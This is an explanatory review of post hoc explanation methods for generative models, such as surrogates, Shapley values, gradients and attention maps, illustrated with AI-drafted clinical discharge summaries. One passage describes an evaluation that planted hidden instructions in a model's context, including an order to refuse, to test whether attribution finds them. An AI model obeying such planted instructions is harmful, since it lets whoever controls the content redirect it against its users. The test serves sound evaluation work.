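# Post hoc explanations of generative models: do surrogate models and feature attributions misrepresent how the model works?

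## What a post hoc explanation of a generative model is

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate procedure after the model has been trained. People who rely on generative models to write text or make images often want to know why a particular sentence or image came out as it did. Nobody can read the answer directly from the model's billions of numbers, so researchers use indirect methods. Some fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the original, and use its parts as the explanation. Others compute feature attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations describe what the model computed. The disagreement matters in medicine, where hospitals already use language models to draft parts of the patient record.

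### A wrong plan in a discharge summary

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues asked GPT-4, a generative language model, to write a discharge summary for each of 100 emergency visits from the visit's notes. Physicians then compared the summaries with the notes. For one visit, the final plan in the note was "safe for discharge", but the summary gave as final the plan at sign-out, when one shift hands its patients to the next. That earlier plan was to follow up laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations.

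Suppose a clinician had a tool that the study did not include. The clinician clicks on the incorrect sentence, and the tool highlights the sign-out line in the note as the passage that caused it. What can the clinician conclude from this?

A link between a generated sentence and a passage in the patient's record may show only that the two resemble each other. *LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge-summary system that links generated text to the record by computing textual similarity. Such a link helps a reviewer find the right page, but the similarity calculation contains no information about how the language model arrived at its sentence. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports an error at another hospital, where a GPT-4 summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing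 of a heart valve, as "moderate" when the cardiology note had recorded it as "severe". A similarity tool would probably pair those two sentences because they share most of their words, whether or not the model had drawn on that note.

A highlight can also mark evidence for what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term corroborative attribution for a link from a statement to a source with matching content. It points out that such links do not depend on the model, so the same sources would apply if a different model wrote the same sentence. If the highlight on the sign-out line is read as evidence, it is a mistake, because that line does not support a claim about the final plan.

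Finding what caused a statement requires contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that led a generative language model to produce it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by deleting a sentence from the context and measuring how far the probability of the statement falls. By that standard, the sign-out line may be the right thing to highlight, since the error plausibly began there. In another of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 also wrote of follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the note. For that sentence, an accurate causal tool might highlight nothing, or a symptom that made such a referral likely.

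Even a correct causal highlight does not show why the model used the highlighted text. Suppose that deleting the sign-out line makes the wrong plan much less probable. The model may have used the line because it was near the end of the note, or because its wording resembled the follow-up plans in the training text, and the drop in probability could be the same in both cases. A clinician who takes the highlight to mean "the model mistook the interim plan for the final one" is making an inference that the score does not establish.

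### Generative models and classifiers

Many of the methods behind such highlights began with classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Given a chest X-ray, it might return 0.87 for pneumonia, and anyone who wants an explanation can ask which pixels raised that one number. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) likewise observes that methods that look for input changes that would alter a decision generally presuppose a one-dimensional output, very often a discrete one.

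A generative model produces a new text or image, usually by sampling from a probability distribution fitted to its training examples. An autoregressive language model, the kind that drafts discharge summaries, writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Let $x$ be the prompt, including the patient's record, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the output. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

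At each step, the model takes the prompt and the generated prefix (the tokens it has already written) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule then picks one. The GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues collected had a median length of 235 words, so a typical summary took hundreds of successive predictions, whereas the X-ray classifier makes one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce a model's successive predictions to a single number by letting the user select a statement and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The choice of statement matters because the generated prefix is also an input and can rightly receive a high score, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out.

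A vision-language model uses the same product, except that $x$ now holds an image as well as a prompt. The model cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a vector and processes those vectors alongside the text. Unlike an image classifier, it may give a phrase such as "no pleural effusion" a high probability whatever the image shows, because the phrase is so common in radiology reports. An explanation therefore has to separate the influence of the image from the influence of ordinary report language. Grounding is the dependence of a statement on the image region that shows the finding. Some tools cannot identify that region. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, a tool for clinical summaries by generative models. ClinTrace treats all the patches as one unit, so it can mark a sentence as drawing on the image but cannot show which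 part of the image the sentence draws on.

Diffusion models make images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, often guided by a written prompt. The output is a grid of pixel values with no label, and a different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Someone who wants to know which word of the prompt mattered must first decide how to measure a change in a picture. For models that edit images from written instructions, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses DINOv2, a separate image network, to measure the distance between pictures, and then explains that distance. The resulting word scores therefore depend partly on what DINOv2 treats as similar, whereas a classifier's own class score can be explained without a second network to measure the change.

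Two older kinds of generative model also turn random numbers into images and have no class score to explain. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and to decode such codes into new images.

### Explaining the computation

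Here, "model logic" means the computation that turned a particular input into its output. A language model first converts each token into a vector. Each layer then mixes these vectors using an operation called self-attention. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of this operation as turning each item in the sequence into a weighted sum over the items, with attention scores as the weights. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. No stage of this computation is guaranteed to correspond to a reason a physician would recognise.

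With an inherently interpretable model, the reader can see the quantities the model computes with. An example is a bedside risk score that adds two points for age over 65 and one for diabetes. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. "Post" means after training, not necessarily after the model writes its output. ClinTrace is a borderline case. It takes the attention weights that the model produces while it writes, averages them over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), and credits each generated token to the source sentence with the largest total. The model itself uses the separate weights, along with much else, but never their average. The citation therefore still comes from a procedure added to a finished model, although Yan and colleagues describe ClinTrace as working during generation rather than post hoc.

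Surrogates and attributions are easy to confuse because they are often produced together. A surrogate is a model that predicts the original model's output for a given input, while an attribution is only a list of scores. ContextCite produces both. It fits a linear surrogate to the effect of removing sentences, then uses the surrogate's weights as the sentences' scores, much as LIME and SHAP had done for classifiers. A leave-one-out score needs no surrogate, because it is the change in the original model's score when one sentence is removed. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original's. High fidelity does not establish how the original works, since two quite different computations can give the same outputs on every input tested.

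The methods discussed here are mostly local, meaning that they explain one output for one input. A clinician who doubts a sentence in the model's output needs a local explanation. A hospital choosing a system would rather have a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general, such as whether it tends to favour the latest note over earlier ones. Local explanations can show this only if they are correct and someone collects enough of them.

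A post hoc explanation is right if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes the two for language models and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive but still not match the model's decision process.

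An explanation of a discharge summary can look sensible without identifying what influenced the text. Williams and colleagues counted seven errors in which GPT-4 supplied return precautions, the advice on when a patient should come back, although the readable part of the note had none. The model can evidently write this advice without a source. If a note does contain the advice, highlighting it as the source looks sensible, yet deleting it might barely change the summary. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how what a generative language model learned in training can mask the influence of a passage in the context. Conversely, a high attribution score on a section heading looks like a malfunction, but it may accurately reflect what influenced the output.

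The clinical literature also uses "faithfulness" in another sense. When Yan and colleagues report that withholding the least-grounded fifth of one model's output raised faithfulness from 61.7% to 72.6%, they mean that the source supported a larger share of the remaining sentences. A summary can be faithful in this sense even if an explanation misrepresents how the model produced it.

Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes these reasons from attribution because they justify an output but do not isolate the inputs that influenced it. A separate literature covers them.

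### Clinical uses and the three positions

Summarizing patient records is the use most directly relevant to the opening case. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare 292 summaries by GPT-4o, a later generative model, with physicians' own, without telling them which was which. The correctness ratings did not differ significantly, but both reviewers trusted the model's version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. In the hospital's live system, clinicians must review and edit each draft, which is when they would see a highlight.

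Many faults in AI-drafted discharge summaries are omissions, which leave no text for a feature attribution to explain. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a Stanford pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro in which physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They noted omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. To investigate why a diagnosis is missing, someone must first notice the omission, then write the missing sentence and examine why the model gave it a low probability.

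Vision-language models can draft radiology reports and answer questions about a scan, and the radiologist wants to know whether a finding came from the image. Other generative models, trained on sequences of medical events, simulate a patient's possible futures. A clinician can run many timelines and use the share that include a readmission as the risk, so an explanation has to account for a proportion over many samples. Developers also generate synthetic scans to train or test other systems. The generator may have tied a disease to an incidental feature, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, and if an explanation misses this, the link could pass into the next system.

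Critics, including Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), argue that a surrogate must differ from the black box it approximates, so its explanation of the model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Defenders argue that an approximation is still useful if it predicts how the output will change when the input does, and if users know how often it fails. Others would rather test the outputs themselves and trace each statement to a source that a clinician can check, regardless of how the model produced it.

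## How surrogates and attribution scores are computed

Researchers compute attribution scores in two main ways. Perturbation methods delete parts of the prompt, run the model again and measure what changes. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could use them on a commercial model that it accesses over the internet. White-box methods use quantities inside the model, mainly gradients and attention weights, so they require a copy of the model. Most surrogate methods use perturbation.

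### Turning generated text into a number

Every method here explains a number, and a generated text is not a number. When the model's probabilities are available, the usual choice is the log-probability of the text that the model originally wrote. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, a framework for attributing the output of generative language models, and average the log-probability over the tokens:

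$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

The original output $y$, of length $\ell$, stays fixed, while $x$ is whichever version of the prompt the experimenter supplies. The model computes the probability of each token of $y$ in turn, without generating new text. If $S$ falls sharply when the medication list is missing from the record, the model would have been much less likely to write the same text without that list.

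ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, converts the probability $p$ of a selected statement to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A linear model can predict any real number, so it can fit this value more easily than a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1.

The choice of scale also affects whether two passages seem to interact. Suppose a statement has probability 0.8, deleting either passage alone lowers it to 0.4, and deleting both lowers it to 0.2. On a log scale, each deletion subtracts the same amount whether or not the other passage is present, so the effects add up. On the raw scale, deleting the first passage lowers the probability by 0.4 when the second is present but only by 0.2 when it isn't.

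Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these, MExGen has the model generate a new output from each altered prompt and measures how similar the new output is to the original output. The similarity can be the cosine between the two outputs' sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), or BERTScore, which matches the word vectors of the two texts. It can also be the probability that a second language model assigns to the original output given the new one.

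These measures do not all give the same explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared them on DistilBART, a small generative model that summarizes news articles. The rankings based on BERTScore and on embedding similarity correlated at 0.91, but the ranking based on log-probability correlated with the text-only rankings at only 0.43 to 0.58. Switching from probabilities to text similarity will therefore probably change some of the highlights, even when the model and the article stay the same.

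### Masking the prompt

The next step is to split the prompt into parts. ContextCite normally uses sentences. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those, so it doesn't have to test every word of a long document.

A mask records which of the $d$ parts remain. It is a list $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$, where $z_i=1$ keeps part $i$ and $z_i=0$ removes it. Both methods remove a part by deleting its text, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that a placeholder would also be possible. Deleting the medication list from a medical record can make it look as if the patient takes no medication, so the model may respond to the apparent absence of drugs as well as to the loss of information.

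Twenty sentences allow more than a million masks, so these methods test only a sample. ContextCite draws masks uniformly from all possible masks, so a typical trial removes about half the sentences. C-LIME, MExGen's variant of LIME, removes at most two or three parts at a time, so each altered prompt stays close to the original.

### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) as a way to explain classifiers. It fits a simple model $g$ to the original model's behaviour around one input by solving

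$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the original model's score when it receives the masked input, and $G$ is a family of simple models. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masked inputs that are closer to the original, so errors there cost more. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, for example the number of parts that the surrogate uses. With a linear surrogate,

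$$g(z)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i z_i,$$

the weight $w_i$ becomes the attribution score of part $i$. It is the amount by which the surrogate's prediction rises when part $i$ goes back into the prompt. For a generative model, $f$ is one of the numbers from the first step, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

ContextCite counts every sampled mask equally and fits the surrogate with LASSO, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i|w_i|$. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which makes it possible to fit a useful surrogate for a long prompt from a small sample. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the surrogate used 32 masks. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights fit them equally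 well.

LASSO can work if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on summaries and answers generated by Llama-3-8B, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. Even long contexts had few relevant sentences. The Antarctica example had essentially two, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A linear surrogate describes such a case well, but it is less accurate when the effect of one sentence depends on another.

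### Shapley values

Shapley values offer a rule for dividing credit when parts depend on each other. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game, and Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine-learning predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ parts and $f(A)$ the model's score when the prompt contains only the parts in $A$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

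$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(A\cup\{i\})-f(A)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in score when part $i$ is added to the parts in $A$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $A$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in score from adding part $i$ when the parts are added in a random order. The values add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$, the difference between the score with the full prompt and the score with an empty one.

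An exact calculation needs the score for every subset. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression gives the same values if each mask has the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts kept. This is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty prompt and for the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both ends. If the regression uses only a sample of the remaining masks, the results are estimates of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP is thus a surrogate method too, with Shapley values as the weights of its surrogate.

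For long texts, MExGen uses a local version called L-SHAP. To score a part of the text, L-SHAP removes only that part and its near neighbours, so the number of model calls grows in proportion to the text's length.

### A worked example: two drugs and a bleeding warning

In this invented example, a language model writes a bleeding warning whose score is 4 if the record mentions both warfarin and aspirin and 0 otherwise. A second model is additive, so each drug mentioned adds 2 to the score whether or not the other is there. The table gives both models' scores for the four versions of the record, along with the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted to the first model with equal weight on each version.

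| Drugs left in the record | First model (needs both) | Linear surrogate of the first model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Warfarin only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Aspirin only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the first model, if warfarin is added first, it contributes 0 and aspirin then contributes 4. If aspirin is added first, it contributes 0 and warfarin then contributes 4. Each drug's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 2. In the additive model, each drug contributes 2 in either order, so the Shapley values are again 2 and 2, although the two models work differently.

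Deleting aspirin from the record removes the whole warning score in the first model and half of it in the second. Someone who has only the values "warfarin 2, aspirin 2" cannot predict which will happen.

The linear surrogate of the first model also has weights of 2 and 2, with an intercept of −1. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that it accounts for, is 2/3. The same fit to the additive model has an intercept of 0 and an $R^2$ of 1. The evidence that the first model is not additive is therefore in the intercept and the $R^2$, which are missing from a display that shows only the weights.

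Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the two models. Removing either drug from the full record lowers the first model's score from 4 to 0, so each drug gets 4, compared with 2 each in the additive model. But the first model's two leave-one-out scores add up to 8, twice the score they are supposed to explain. Leave-one-out scores can also miss repeated evidence. Suppose a third model gives the warning a score of 4 if either drug appears. Removing one drug then changes nothing, so both get 0, although their Shapley values are still 2 each. Medical notes often repeat facts, so this problem is likely to come up.

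The choice of masks can change the scores as much as the choice of method. If we fit the first model's surrogate only to the full record and the two records with one drug missing, its weights become 4 and 4 and its intercept −4. It fits these three records perfectly, which is better than the earlier fit, but the scores have doubled. LIME counts inputs near the original more heavily, which pushes its surrogate's weights in the same direction.

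L-SHAP's scores also depend on where the drugs appear in the record. Suppose it considers one neighbour on each side and can remove both, the setting that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for their larger models. If warfarin and aspirin are on adjacent lines in the middle of a record whose other lines don't matter, each gets 2. If they are on distant lines, aspirin is always present when L-SHAP tests warfarin, and warfarin is always present when it tests aspirin, so each gets 4, even though the model treats the two records identically.

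### Accuracy and cost on generated text

Leave-one-out needs one model call for each part of the prompt, plus one for the full prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, in which the contexts averaged 166 sentences and the longest had 872. ContextCite can work with 32 calls at any context length if only a few sentences matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how much accuracy ContextCite loses by saving computation. They used two generative models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. They measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell after they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients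 and embedding similarity across the collections and models. Using up to 256 masks could improve its results further. Both measures define importance by deletion, so they favour methods that also work by deletion.

A test with a planted cause is more independent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that changed the model's response, such as an order to refuse the request. ContextCite scored the planted instruction above every other sentence more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but an instruction that takes over the response is an unusually strong cause, and two of the sets of attacks had only 20 and 22 examples. When a hidden instruction added one wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer, ContextCite could fail to rank the instruction first, although it still ranked it in the top three.

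In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then found that the model refused even without the planted text, so the sentence about the protester was apparently the real cause.

For C-LIME, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend five to ten model calls per part of the input, whereas standard LIME makes thousands of calls by default, regardless of input length. They tested MExGen on eight combinations of a generative model and a task, either summarizing news or answering questions. They deleted the highest-scoring parts of each text until 20% of its tokens were gone and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. A larger area means the method found more influential text.

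C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, in seven of the eight comparisons. The areas for C-LIME and PartitionSHAP were 56.4 and 38.5 for Llama-3-8B answering questions, and 13.6 and 9.4 for DistilBART on one set of news articles. The exception was Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, on another set of news articles, where C-LIME's area was 32.1 and PartitionSHAP's was 33.2.

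Plain leave-one-out came within 2.5 points of C-LIME on every combination, so the surrogate added little to a much simpler calculation, at least on this measure. This may be partly because MExGen used leave-one-out to pick the important sentences for the larger models, and used C-LIME only for the phrases and words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which highlights better explained how DistilBART had generated a summary. BERTScore highlights got 57% of the votes and log-probability highlights got 35%. In the deletion tests, however, log-probability had been more dependable across different measures of change. The practitioners could see the article, the summary and the highlights, but not the model's computation, so their votes are evidence of plausibility.

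### A surrogate trained in advance

ContextCite and MExGen fit a new surrogate for every output they explain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes ESCI, which trains one surrogate in advance on a large collection of prompts and responses from the target model. ESCI then uses that surrogate to train a small network that scores the sentences of any new prompt.

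The surrogate is an energy-based model. It converts the sentences of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into vectors and returns a single number, the energy $E(x,y)$, which should be low for a genuine pair. Training compares each genuine pair with a set $\mathcal N$ of false ones and minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}+\sum_{(x',y')\in\mathcal N}e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in energy count. Some false pairs contain a response from a person or from another language model, which trains the surrogate to recognize the target model's style. Others combine part of one prompt with part of an unrelated response, which trains it to recognize what belongs together.

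The small network then chooses prompt sentences for a given output sentence. Its training rewards selections that have low energy when paired with the output sentence and leave a high-energy remainder. It also penalizes long selections.

An energy model is a looser surrogate than LIME's, which has to predict how the target model's score changes when a sentence is removed. The energy model can succeed by detecting which prompts and responses match, even if the sentence that matches the response had no influence on it. ESCI can update its surrogate with the target model's answers to masked prompts, but its developers found this step optional on their benchmarks, and they describe the method as observational rather than causal.

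In one diagnostic test, the surrogate had to rank a prompt sentence that supported a response above a distractor on the same topic, and it did so in 95.4% of 500 cases. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the cases, using logical support as the standard. The test therefore rules out simple topic matching, but a sentence can support a response whether or not the target model used it.

Another test went back to the target models, the generative models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had written short biographies from lists of facts. Each model wrote again from the selected facts alone, and then from all the other facts. The score was how much better the first version preserved the target sentence. A version of LIME that, like ESCI, saw only text scored higher than ESCI on every measure for both models. On logical entailment, ESCI scored 0.108 on Llama, compared with 0.131 for LIME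 and −0.244 for random selection. On Gemma, ESCI scored 0.228 and LIME 0.250. The gap between the two methods was much larger on embedding similarity, where ESCI scored 0.023 and LIME 0.301 on Llama.

ESCI's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer calls to the target model when there are many prompts to explain. It uses 20,000 calls for training and none afterwards. The LIME version used 1,000 calls per prompt, so it reaches the same total after 20 prompts. ContextCite needs at least 32 calls per explanation, so 20,000 calls would produce up to 625 explanations, but it also needs the model's probabilities, which ESCI does not. A hospital that audits thousands of summaries from a commercial model that returns only text could still find ESCI worthwhile, if it accepts less accurate scores and retrains ESCI for each new model and task.

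### Gradients

With a copy of the model, researchers can use gradients to measure influence without deleting anything. The gradient of a score with respect to an input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. Each token is a vector, so it has one gradient for each number in it. A simple method multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input number and adds up the products for the token. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

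A single gradient describes only a small neighbourhood of the actual input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tested mainly on classifiers, adds up gradients along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a row of zero vectors, to the real input $x$. For input number $i$ and score $F$,

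$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores satisfy the completeness identity

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x'),$$

so together they account for the entire difference between the real input and the baseline. The identity follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points sufficient, and each point needs its own gradient calculation.

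The two-drug example shows how integrating along a path changes the scores. Let $w$ and $a$ measure how strongly warfarin and aspirin are present, from 0 to 1, and let the warning score be $F=4wa$. This matches the first model whenever each drug is either absent or fully present. At the full input, both gradients are 4, so gradient times input gives 4 and 4, as leave-one-out did. Along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 4 and integrates to 2, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. It also gives 2 and 2 for the additive model $F=2w+2a$, so completeness does not help to tell the two models apart.

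For text, the point halfway between a zero vector and the vector for "warfarin" corresponds to no word, yet the model's behaviour at such points contributes to the score. Changing the baseline changes the path and can change the scores, though each set of scores is complete relative to its own baseline.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest source of scores, because the model computes them anyway while it writes. When a generative language model chooses its next token, each attention head compares a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k_i$ from each earlier token:

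$$\lambda_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}.$$

In this formula, $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then outputs $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$, where the value vectors $v_i$ carry the tokens' content. Raw attention methods use the weights $\lambda_i$ as scores, averaged over the heads in one layer or, as in ClinTrace, in all layers.

A large attention weight means that the head drew heavily on a token's value vector, but that vector may have had little effect on the next word. This could be one reason why raw attention is an unreliable attribution score. In the ContextCite tests, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

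Another weakness of raw attention in the later layers is that the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. For example, the top layer may attend strongly to "daily" and not at all to "warfarin", but the drug name may still have reached the output if the vector at "daily" took in information from "warfarin" one layer earlier.

Attention rollout follows such indirect routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Let $A_\ell$ be the average attention matrix of layer $\ell$, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position that it reads from. Rollout computes

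$$\tilde A_\ell=\left(\tfrac12A_\ell+\tfrac12I\right)\tilde A_{\ell-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward unchanged. If the top layer gives "daily" a weight of 0.8, and "daily" gave "warfarin" a weight of 0.5 one layer below, rollout halves both weights, and this route contributes $0.4\times0.25=0.1$ to the score of "warfarin". Raw attention in the top layer would have given "warfarin" a score of zero. Rollout still ignores the value vectors, and the factor of one half is a convention, not measured from the model.

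Another approach combines attention with gradients. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM for generative language models. For each new token, they compute how sensitive its logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is to every component $c$ of an attention layer's output. With $w_c$ for that sensitivity, the score of input token $i$ in one layer is

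$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big).$$

A token now scores highly only if the layer used it and its content raised the logit. Huang and Chan sum the scores across several layers and repeat the calculation at each generation step.

Two choices in the method make the scores easier to read but less faithful to the model's computation. Taking the maximum with zero discards every token that lowered the logit, such as a line in the record that was evidence against the warning. The method also replaces the attention weights $\lambda_i$ with rescaled similarities between queries and keys, because the real weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens. This makes the map smoother, but the model did not use these replacement weights when it generated the text.

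White-box and perturbation scores can disagree sharply about the same output. In the biography tests of *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, the sentence that rollout ranked first was at or near the top of the leave-one-out ranking only 11.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a LIME surrogate that used the model's probabilities. LIME and leave-one-out agree partly because they measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement alone does not show that rollout is wrong.

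### Explaining generated images

Perturbation also works for images, but it takes more compute. For each altered editing instruction, SMILE must run all the denoising steps to generate a new image, starting from the same noise each time.

Cross-attention maps don't require the repeated generation. A text-to-image diffusion model represents the emerging image as a grid of vectors. At each step, every grid position $u$ has a query and each prompt token $j$ has a key. The attention formula uses these to compute a weight $A_{u,j}$, which determines how much of token $j$'s value vector goes to position $u$. Plotting one token's weights over the grid gives a heat map for that word.

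Each attention head, layer and denoising step has its own map. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) enlarges these maps to the size of the picture and adds them together for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. With the prompt "chest X-ray with a pacemaker", a user would hope the combined map for "pacemaker" highlights the device.

A word's cross-attention map shows where the image network read the word's vector, but not how the word affected the picture. The weights at each position must sum to 1 across the prompt tokens, so some token gets weight even where none of them matters. The text encoder also mixes information between words before the image network reads them, so the vector for "pacemaker" may contain information from another word in the prompt, such as "chest". An area that gives the "pacemaker" vector high weight may therefore owe its appearance to either word.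 Deleting the word and generating again from the same noise would test its effect directly, although the rest of the picture may also change.

Many GANs and VAEs take no prompt, so there are no words to score. *PXGen* (2025) explains GANs, VAEs and diffusion models through example images instead. The user supplies a set of images called anchors and chooses criteria for measuring each anchor against the model. Intrinsic criteria use the model's own computation. For a VAE, one could measure how accurately the model compresses and rebuilds the anchor. Extrinsic criteria use something outside the model, such as a separate image network that measures how similar the anchor is to generated pictures.

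Each anchor then has a short list of values. *PXGen* treats these values as coordinates and uses standard algorithms to select a few representative anchors. The k-center algorithm picks anchors so that every other anchor is close to one of them, while k-dispersion picks anchors that are far apart. For example, if the anchors are real chest X-rays and the generator is a VAE, the selected images might show that the VAE reconstructs normal X-rays well but those with surgical hardware badly.

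That is a global explanation, useful to a developer who wants to know which patients the synthetic scans will represent poorly. It depends on the anchors, so if they include no films of children, the method cannot reveal how the generator handles such films.

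## The case that these explanations misrepresent the model

Different explanation methods can give the same line of a patient's record very different scores. Better settings might reduce the disagreement, but some critics think the problem is more fundamental. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument, that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She was writing about classifiers and risk scores, not generative models.

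### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The original would also have been interpretable, since people can understand the explanation. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore depart from it somewhere, and the user may not know where. Hackstadt repeats this argument almost unchanged in *Beyond Explainability*, a 2026 student essay on clinical AI, and adds that a meta-analysis found low fidelity in explanations of medical images.

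Rudin's argument works against a surrogate offered as a stand-in for the whole model, but not against narrower claims. For example, someone might claim that deleting the sign-out line from the emergency note lowers the log-probability of the wrong plan by 3. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this claim, and it can be exactly right even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. The argument shows that explanations are incomplete, but an incomplete explanation misrepresents the model only if it leads someone to believe something false.

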